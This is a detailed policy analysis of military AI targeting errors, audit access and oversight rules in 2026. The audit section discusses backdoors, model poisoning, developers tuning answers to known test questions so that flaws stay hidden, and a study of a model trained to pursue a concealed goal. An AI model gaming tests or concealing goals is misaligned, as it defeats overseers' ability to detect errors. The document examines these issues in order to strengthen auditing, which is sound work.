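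The sources who describe excessive confidence in Maven are describing automation bias, but how much it was to blame is uncertain. Checking the recommendation against the target database would have seemed to confirm it, because both contained the same mistake, so an analyst would have needed another source. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies. An analyst could presumably have made the same comparison, but would have needed a reason to do it for this target and not the other 999. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

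The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. In March, Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but still had not formally released any findings. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the US midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

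Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument applies whatever Maven's role was, because a commander should know how old the evidence is regardless of who or what proposed the target.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a US intelligence report wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed this in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

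Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts the events as CNN's four anonymous sources described them. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then also used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

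Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. They discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war."

The formatting step may have done as much damage as the inference, even though it added no new claim about the cargo, as far as CNN's account shows. Officers know that an answer in a chat window came from a chatbot, but they may assume that an analyst has already traced each claim in a standard report to a source.

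Automation bias is a more likely explanation here than at Minab, because the evidence against the output seems to have been available to the analyst. Officials found the error by examining the intelligence behind the report, some of which the analyst had used to question the chatbot. Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but notes that it is unclear from CNN's report exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the error. The analyst may have skipped the sources, or may have read them and found the chatbot's reasoning convincing.

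Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the description of the report as "entirely false" comes from a single source. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. But the chatbot could instead have misread a real entry in the manifest, because many industrial parts have both ordinary and nuclear uses. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times reported that Central Command did not immediately comment.

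The officials who stopped the boarding had advantages that the people approving targets for Minab lacked. They had one ship to check, and boarding a Chinese vessel was serious enough to justify a second look. They could also still call off the operation while aircraft were in the air. The school at Minab was one entry on a very long target list, and missiles hit it within hours of the start of the war.

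Still, the check came very late, and the military can't count on it happening next time. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Its sources said comparable errors had happened before, but CNN's account, as others relay it, does not establish whether officials caught any such errors or acted on them.

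### Did civilian harm rise after Maven arrived in Somalia?

These cases show how errors got through, but not how often. More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The public learns about only a few of the mistakes. The coalition knew at once when a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft, because the loss was its own, but a strike that kills the wrong people in enemy territory may never become public as an error unless survivors, journalists or investigators pursue it.

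Project Maven's image-recognition algorithms reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by Katrina Manson. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis published by Airwars on 18 November 2026, Shabibi (2026) finds that civilian harm increased after the algorithms were introduced, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

The lack of any visible reduction matters because advocates of AI targeting often promise more precise strikes. But this doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven's algorithms aided, so researchers can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. They have to compare the periods before and after its arrival.

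The rules for strikes also changed between those periods. President Trump loosened them in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and US forces then struck more often. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Looser rules could have increased civilian harm even if the algorithms had no effect.

Whether civilian harm appears to have risen or fallen also depends on the measure. Suppose that 20 strikes harm 10 civilians in one year, and 60 strikes harm 18 in the next. Total harm has risen by 80%, while harm per strike has fallen by 40%. An advocate of the new software would cite the fall and a critic the rise, but neither figure shows how much of the change the software caused.

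If Maven helped US forces find more targets and therefore carry out more strikes, total harm is the fairer measure of its effect, because it includes the harm from those extra strikes. If commanders would have ordered the extra strikes anyway, harm per strike is more informative. Analysts need records of why each strike took place to tell which happened.

Iraq and Syria can't serve as a comparison group without Maven, because its algorithms arrived there in the same month. A better study would use another country where US forces kept striking without the software, and would check whether civilian harm in the two places had followed similar trends before Maven arrived. Declassified records of which strikes used Maven would be better still, although commanders may have used it for the hardest cases, which would skew the comparison.

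Early versions of Maven could plausibly have caused harm by misidentifying objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions, such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the software in use in late 2026, and they don't show how often anyone acted on a wrong identification.

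Harm can also follow a correct detection. During the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's reporting. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

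Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so checking its output would not have revealed an error. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat. The commander could have waited or asked for more evidence about them. Without the detection, the men might well have driven home unnoticed.

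## How do restricted audit rights affect the detection of errors?

Shabibi could not establish whether Maven caused the rise in civilian harm in Somalia, because the US military does not disclose which strikes its algorithms aided. Analysts inside the military can face a similar problem when secrecy, contracts or missing records prevent them from comparing one case with many others.

Suppose a classifier mistakes six in ten drilling rigs for rocket launchers. Forty analysts each see two rigs a year, so the classifier gets 48 of the 80 wrong. Most analysts see one or two mistakes, months apart, and put them down to chance. An auditor with all 80 cases in one list would notice the pattern almost at once.

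Analysts who examine one output at a time are also unlikely to find stale data that several systems share, such as the old database entry behind the Minab strike. An analyst who uses a classifier only during a dry summer learns nothing about how it performs in snow.

| Restriction | What an auditor can't do | Errors likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy and contract terms | Examine the training data, the scoring method or the supplier's own tests | A flaw in the design, such as a missing category for drilling rigs |
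| Classification and compartments | Compare cases that different units hold | The same mistake in several units, or a stale record that one unit has already corrected |
| Missing logs | Match outputs with what the objects turned out to be | Missed targets, or errors that began with a software update |
| Too few testers or too little time | Try the system often enough in enough conditions | Rare failures, and failures in snow, dust or jamming |

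### A bias that single cases did not reveal

The best-known example of what researchers can find with full access comes from American healthcare, so it is only an analogy for military systems. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

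The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of illness. This was a mistake because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so it would have passed a test of whether it did what its developers had built it to do.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. They needed both the scores and the health records to see the gap, and they could explain it only because they also knew that the algorithm predicted cost. They calculated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

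A target-ranking tool could have the same kind of flaw. If its developers trained it to predict which sites earlier commanders chose to strike, it would learn those commanders' habits, including any bad ones. Each recommendation would look reasonable to an officer with the same habits.

### Trade secrets and contract terms

In a second civilian case, people had a score but no way to verify it. Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers over low ratings. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets, and the district did not check the results.

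In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' union's claim of unfair procedure go forward because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The union's expert had much more access to the software than any teacher did, but still could not reproduce the scores. Finding a mistake would also not have been enough to get it fixed. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

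The court did not find that any particular score was wrong. A teacher with a surprisingly low rating could suspect a typing error or a software bug, but could not tell either from an accurate judgement of bad teaching. An analyst who distrusts the order of a target list but can't see the weights behind it has much the same problem.

Contracts determine much of what military users can examine. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined 13 AI purchases by four departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense. Officials reported trouble with intellectual property rights, contract terms, testing and access to experts. The sample was too small and selective to show how common each problem is. GAO also found that the Pentagon did not require staff to record lessons from these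 purchases, so an office that had developed good contract wording on data rights or tests had no routine way to share it. The Pentagon agreed to change this.

Some agencies buy AI as a service, in which the supplier provides outputs on an ongoing basis. Unless the contract prevents it, the supplier could change the model after the government has tested it, and the audit would then cover a version no longer in use.

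Even the buyer of a conventional weapon can struggle to get data. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO review, in which Air Force officials had difficulty getting timely access to program data for the T-7A, a new training jet. Cybersecurity rules also made large files hard to transfer.

### Is it enough to query the system?

A supplier might offer a compromise called **black-box access**, in which auditors can submit any picture or question and see the answer, but nothing else. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this leaves too much hidden. They compare it with two other kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors study the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the model's code, documentation and training data, details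 of how it is used, and the developer's own test results.

Auditors who can only test a classifier by submitting inputs have to guess which ones matter, because there are far too many to try them all. If nobody thinks to submit a picture of a drilling rig, the classifier passes. An auditor who could read the list of training categories would see, without running any tests, that drilling rigs were missing.

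Queries also test all the parts of a system together. Suppose a chatbot has a filter that removes unsupported claims before the user sees them. Auditors who get sound answers can't tell whether the model is reliable or the filter is removing its mistakes. The difference matters if another unit later uses the same model without the filter.

Developers who know the test questions can make errors harder to detect by adjusting the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't solve this problem, because its explanations tend not to match what produced the answer.

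White-box access helps most with deliberate attacks. An auditor who can see an image classifier's internal calculations can work out which small pixel changes would lower the "launcher" score fastest. That could expose cheap camouflage that an auditor trying patterns one by one might never find. Casper and colleagues also note that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only on a particular input.

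Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a model has no failures, though a single query can reveal one. Studying the model's internals can provide some evidence that failures are absent, although Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect and hard to apply to large models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for querying. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that queries work on any model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system behaves. The last advantage is important because training records might suggest that a classifier will confuse masts with launch rails, but somebody still has to show it pictures of masts to find out.

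For a target classifier, the best compromise is probably to let auditors query the model and read its documentation. They could use the training categories and the supplier's test results to choose which pictures to try, and the supplier wouldn't have to hand over the model. Internal access becomes more valuable when the concern is sabotage or an enemy who studies the system for weaknesses.

Casper and colleagues reviewed technical research on attacks, explanations and datasets. They did not compare how many errors auditors found with different levels of access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and so has a stake in the answer.

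*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have failed for other reasons. The experiment also involved only one planted flaw in a chatbot, so it doesn't show how many errors a military auditor would miss for lack of access.

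### Classification and compartments

Classification limits who may see information, and compartments divide it further among people with clearance. Each unit may therefore hold too few cases to recognise a problem.

Suppose a software update raises the share of a classifier's flags that are wrong from 20% to 30%. A unit that follows up 20 flags a month would then expect six wrong ones instead of four. But even at the old rate, six or more would occur by chance in about one month in five, so nobody would be alarmed. If ten such units pooled their results for a month, they would find about 60 wrong flags in 200, when the old rate would lead them to expect 40. At the old rate, a total of 60 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a thousand.

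Secrecy can also make a system's achievements hard to judge. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, an opinion article, describes SABLE SPEAR, a project in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked a small company to map fentanyl distribution with AI. The software reportedly identified 100% more companies engaged in illicit activity than older methods did, and 400% more people. An outsider has no way to find out whether the additional people were traffickers or innocent, and the figures would be just as high either way.

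Outsiders may not know which systems to ask about. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon does not have to publish a list of its uses of AI. GAO's staff had to select cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities. *AI on the battlefield* quotes Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, as saying that military AI is harder to observe than a weapon because "everything happens in an interface".

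A congressional auditor with the right clearance can get past some of these barriers, but not if the auditor doesn't know that a relevant record exists in another compartment. The Pentagon's target developers were presumably cleared to read the analyst's note about the school at Minab.

### Missing logs

A cleared auditor can examine a secret log years later, but only if someone made one at the time. To work out how often a classifier is right, the auditor needs to know what it displayed, which version of the software was running, what the analyst decided, and what the object turned out to be.

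If the log leaves out the software version, the auditor can't connect a rise in errors with an update. If it contains only the flags that analysts confirmed, the auditor can't tell whether they rejected good advice. And if nobody records what the objects turned out to be, the auditor can measure only how often analysts agreed with the software, however many decisions the log contains.

Missed targets are the hardest errors to find afterwards, because the software created no flag for anyone to follow up. The detector in the earlier example left 9,410 objects unflagged, and five of them were real targets. An auditor who examined a random 300 of those objects would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the five. The auditor would need to examine about 1,200 to have an even chance. Either check is possible only if somebody kept the footage of the unflagged objects, which takes storage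 space and seems pointless at the time.

The arithmetic shows why a missing log would hide errors, but not how often military logs are missing or incomplete. An audit could start by measuring this.

### Fewer testers and less time

Testers who have full access can still miss a failure if they run too few trials. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a failure occurs once in 100 cases, 50 trials will miss it 61% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. Testers who want a 5% chance of missing such a failure in each of clear weather, dust, snow, darkness and jamming need 300 trials per condition, or 1,500 altogether.

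In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major weapon systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its workforce and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He cut nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The group responsible for land warfare went from 19 posts to four, then to five.

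The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in the same fiscal year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that, besides the staff cuts, the reasons included finished tests, cancelled programs, mergers and the office's own decisions that oversight was no longer necessary.

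The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. They lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors. An overseer without that background might not notice that a test plan omitted jamming, and a tool that merges radio signals with video could then be used in battle without anyone knowing how it handles false signals. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and it lost some of its secure rooms for handling classified information.

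The Pentagon gave the office a technical director and a new group for space and strategic warfare, refilled some posts, and streamlined some procedures. But the remaining staff took on much of the work of those who had left, and GAO found that this was more than they could handle. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

In August 2026 the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says that the cuts to the office will save money. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained that his department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

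A separate Pentagon office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

GAO's findings are good evidence that the test office has less capacity, but weaker evidence that more errors are going undetected. Much of the testimony comes from staff whose colleagues left, and it concerns weapon systems in general, not decision support software. Defense News also notes that GAO identified a risk rather than a confirmed failure. If the risk is real, some failures will take time to appear, because the missing tests would have revealed them early.

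Fast deployment also reduces testing. A Pentagon official boasted that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Unless testers had access before the release, four days is very little time to learn how the model fails on intelligence reports, though it may be enough to connect the model to military networks.

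### What the supplier knows and what the user knows

To discover that military staff are relying on a model for a task it does badly, somebody needs knowledge from both the supplier and the military. The supplier knows how it trained and tested the model, while the military knows what its staff used the model for and how the missions turned out.

Anthropic, which supplied its language model Claude to the Pentagon, lacked the second kind. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that one company official worried mainly that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company could not see how the military used its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had helped to plan the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic told a court in April that it had no visibility into its models after the Pentagon deployed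 them and no "kill switch", but that the Pentagon could test them before deployment. Such tests help, but they cover only the uses that testers expect.

Defense One reports that the big AI companies can't give military units the in-depth support they need to understand the conditions in which these tools are used. A former senior military official guessed that a company had at most one or two people on site helping daily users. A staff officer could therefore have asked Claude for a list of targets without hearing that Anthropic had never validated it for that task.

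The public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mostly about control. Pentagon officials say the company first presented 25 pages of restrictions. By February 2026 two restrictions were left. Anthropic would supply Claude only with assurances that the military would not use it for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the missile maker Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

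The Pentagon reasonably worried about hidden errors. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that a rogue developer might "poison" a model so that it failed or tricked its users. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. An appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A subtly worse answer would be much harder to detect than an open refusal, which users can see and work around. The Pentagon would need deep access to the model to look for the cause.

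Anthropic replied that it could not interfere once the Pentagon had deployed Claude. It also had reason to worry about people relying on outputs they weren't trained to evaluate. But a ban on certain uses would not have given the company any records of the uses it allowed, so most of the audit problem would have remained even if Anthropic had won completely.

The courts have split, partly because the government made two designations under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describing the government's record as "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the judge called the designation in that case "unlawful retaliation".

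On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*.

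By August, Pentagon officials said they had stopped using Claude in Maven and had replaced it in almost all the other military systems that once used it. The National Security Agency could still use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, experimentally.

Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in the Washington case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description also fits the language models that replaced Claude. Changing suppliers removed Anthropic's restrictions, but it did not by itself help the Pentagon understand how its new models work. What staff had learned about Claude's mistakes also may not apply to its replacements.

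### The case for secrecy, and ways to audit despite it

There are good reasons to keep some information from auditors. If an auditor published the finding that a classifier fails at dusk, an enemy would know when to move its launchers. A log that traces an output to an informant's tip could get the informant killed. An enemy who obtained a copy of the classifier could use white-box methods to design camouflage against it. Suppliers also worry that an auditor might pass valuable methods to a competitor.

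These are strong arguments for controlling who carries out an audit and what they publish, but much weaker arguments for having no audit. Without an audit, the system would still fail at dusk, and the enemy may find the failure before the military does.

Casper and colleagues suggest bringing auditors to the developer's premises, where they can examine a model in a secure room without taking a copy. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Auditors of a targeting system would need security clearances, permission to see several compartments of classified information, and secure rooms, which the Pentagon's own test office has been losing.

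Another method keeps auditors away from the sensitive material. They write tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit them for someone else to run on the real system. An auditor could check whether a fusion tool counts one source twice without reading any intercepts. Casper and colleagues warn that designing thorough and secure remote access is still an open research problem, because some outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

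Tests on withheld data are simpler. The military collects footage that the supplier has never seen, labels it, and measures how well the system does. This works without the supplier revealing its model or the military revealing its footage. The supplier also can't tune the system to the test unless it repeatedly receives detailed results from the same footage. The weakness is that the test can miss errors in situations nobody thought to include, such as farm machinery at dusk. Adding every error that analysts discover in the field would help, which is another reason to keep good logs.

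Some audits need hardly any secret information. In the example of the software update, each of the ten units could report only how many flags it had followed up each month and how many were wrong. These counts would show that the classifier had got worse without exposing a source, a location or a line of code. Finding out why would still require someone with deeper access.

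## Who may contest or overrule a recommendation under present rules?

Suppose the analyst opens the footage and concludes that the supposed launcher is a drilling rig. A rule could help her by making someone responsible for judging the evidence, entitling her to see it, obliging someone to answer her objection, or giving someone the power to stop the strike. Present rules mostly give duties and powers to commanders. Analysts get some information and, in the intelligence agencies, someone to complain to, but an analyst's objection cannot halt a strike under any of the rules below.

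| Rule | What it gives people who face a recommendation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take precautions in attack | Planners and commanders must check the target, and call off the attack if it proves to be civilian | Binding law |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Operators of weapon systems get controls and displays that leave room for judgement | 2023 text, with an update due since September |
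| Pentagon AI principles | Relevant staff get an understanding of the system, and someone can switch it off | Adopted in 2020 |
| 2024 US framework for national security AI | Readers get a warning when a report rests only on AI output | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Analytic ombudsman | Intelligence analysts get someone to hear complaints about poor or biased analysis | Required by a 2004 law |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Users and approvers get training against automation bias | Voluntary |
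| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output | Excludes purely military and national security uses |

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover Maven?

The main US policy on human judgement in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the displays and must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. "Relevant personnel" must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

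These rules mostly concern design. An operator must have the chance to use judgement, but the directive doesn't require anyone to view the footage behind a particular label. It also leaves "appropriate" undefined. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to the missing definition in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and adds that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

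It is unclear whether the directive covers decision support systems. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". But Maven seems to closely match the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which includes systems that identify possible targets, alert an operator to them and rank those already selected, provided the operator chooses which to attack.

But the directive covers these functions only if they belong to a weapon system. The Patriot's software clearly qualifies, because the same system classifies a track and guides an interceptor towards it. Maven is a separate program, and many kinds of aircraft or missile could carry out a strike that it recommends. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers weapons together with the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could stretch this to include Maven,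 but an aircraft can drop a bomb without it, so the more natural reading is that the directive doesn't apply to Maven.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would then have to meet the directive's requirements on testing, displays and auditing. It would not necessarily need a review by the Pentagon's most senior officials, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Even for autonomous weapons, the deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

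On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July and called for tighter definitions. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version since then, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

### Principles, and the orders of 2026

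The Pentagon's five AI principles apply to all its AI, so they cover Maven however "weapon system" is defined. Two of them bear on audits and overrides. The "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the AI, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The "governable" principle requires that the department be able to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

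For the analyst, "traceable" might mean access to a classifier's test results or a list of its training categories. It doesn't guarantee that she can find out where the yellow box on her screen came from. "Governable" means that somebody can switch the classifier off, but if she wants to reject only one label, doing so would also lose the launchers it correctly finds.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026 put speed first. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints. That clause limits what suppliers can forbid but gives analysts no power to contest or overrule a recommendation. The strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute.

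The January memo probably left the requirement for appropriate human judgement in place, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that the memo "apparently removed" it. Trump's order in June to update Directive 3000.09 would make little sense if Hegseth had already abolished the directive. There is better reason to worry about how easily the requirement could disappear. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress.

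### What replaced the 2024 framework

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security, which covered intelligence work as well as weapons. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

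The first of these rules seems to cover the report about the Chinese ship, at least if the report based its claim about the cargo only on the chatbot's answer. The framework was formally still in force that spring, so either the analyst's involvement took the report outside the rule, or the rule applied and did not prevent the error.

Trump's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds the 2024 memorandum behind the framework, along with that memorandum's "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The order requires national security AI to be "controllable", meaning that it must be possible to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, but it doesn't specify who should do this. It makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern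 free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, so it doesn't establish who is accountable for a misidentified target. The order also creates no right that a person could enforce against the government.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, described the change as a removal of guardrails. Whether that description is fair depends partly on the replacement. The memorandum ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September, along with a classified annex. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require human oversight of high-impact AI and a way for affected people to appeal, but agencies could decide that an appeal is inappropriate for most intelligence work.

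ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, requires traceable data, which can help an analyst find grounds for an objection, but the directive doesn't require anyone to answer the objection. Intelligence agencies must now bring their policies into line with the June memorandum, so ICD 505 may change.

Congress has focused on the AI systems themselves. In the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, it told the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for evaluating AI models and monitoring their performance. Monitoring could show that a classifier has become less accurate since an update, but it would not help an analyst who thinks one of the classifier's labels is wrong.

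### Where an analyst can take an objection

A 2004 law, passed after the faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons, requires ODNI to have someone, usually called the analytic ombudsman, whom its analysts can approach about poor tradecraft, bias or political pressure. The ombudsman can advise, arbitrate, make recommendations and start inquiries. Under ICD 203, each intelligence agency must also name a person or office to respond to its analysts' concerns about analytic standards.

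An analyst could go to the ombudsman if a colleague put a chatbot's answer into a report without tracing its sources, because that would breach the standards. But the ombudsman can only recommend a correction. An inquiry could change how an agency uses chatbots, but it may take weeks, which would be far too slow in the case of the lorry.

Agencies can also disagree on the record. National intelligence estimates, the most formal US assessments, must include individual agencies' alternative views. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the United States invaded anyway. Decision-makers can learn from a dissenting footnote that experts disagree, but they are free to ignore it.

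Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees take complaints about serious wrongdoing, but an honest disagreement over whether a lorry is carrying a folded steel mast or a rocket launcher would rarely qualify. Military personnel must report possible violations of the law of war, though usually the strike has already happened by the time they can. They must also refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an order to strike the lorry doesn't look unlawful to the person who receives it if two colleagues have confirmed it as a rocket launcher.

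An analyst with a tactical objection depends on her superiors and her unit's procedures. If the rules had required a named officer to either correct the target record or explain in writing why it should stand, the note an analyst wrote about Minab in 2019 would have become a formal objection.

### The duty to check a target

The law of armed conflict puts a stronger duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) treats these duties as binding customary law.

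How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew under fire can do less than a staff planning a war months ahead. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with a duty to do everything feasible when the target was a fixed site and public satellite images showed its conversion to a school. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that the military could probably have identified the school, since journalists did so from open sources.

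Orenstein explains that, in the US view, an attacker who makes an honest mistake still meets the obligation if they acted on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Whether it is reasonable to rely on a software label depends on how often such labels are right. A commander who knows that five flags in six are false could hardly attack on one flag alone, but one who never asked about the error rate might sincerely believe it. The rule would then reward ignorance, unless the duty to verify includes finding out how well the system performs. Orenstein's reading suggests that it does, because failing to take reasonable steps to verify a target is itself a violation.

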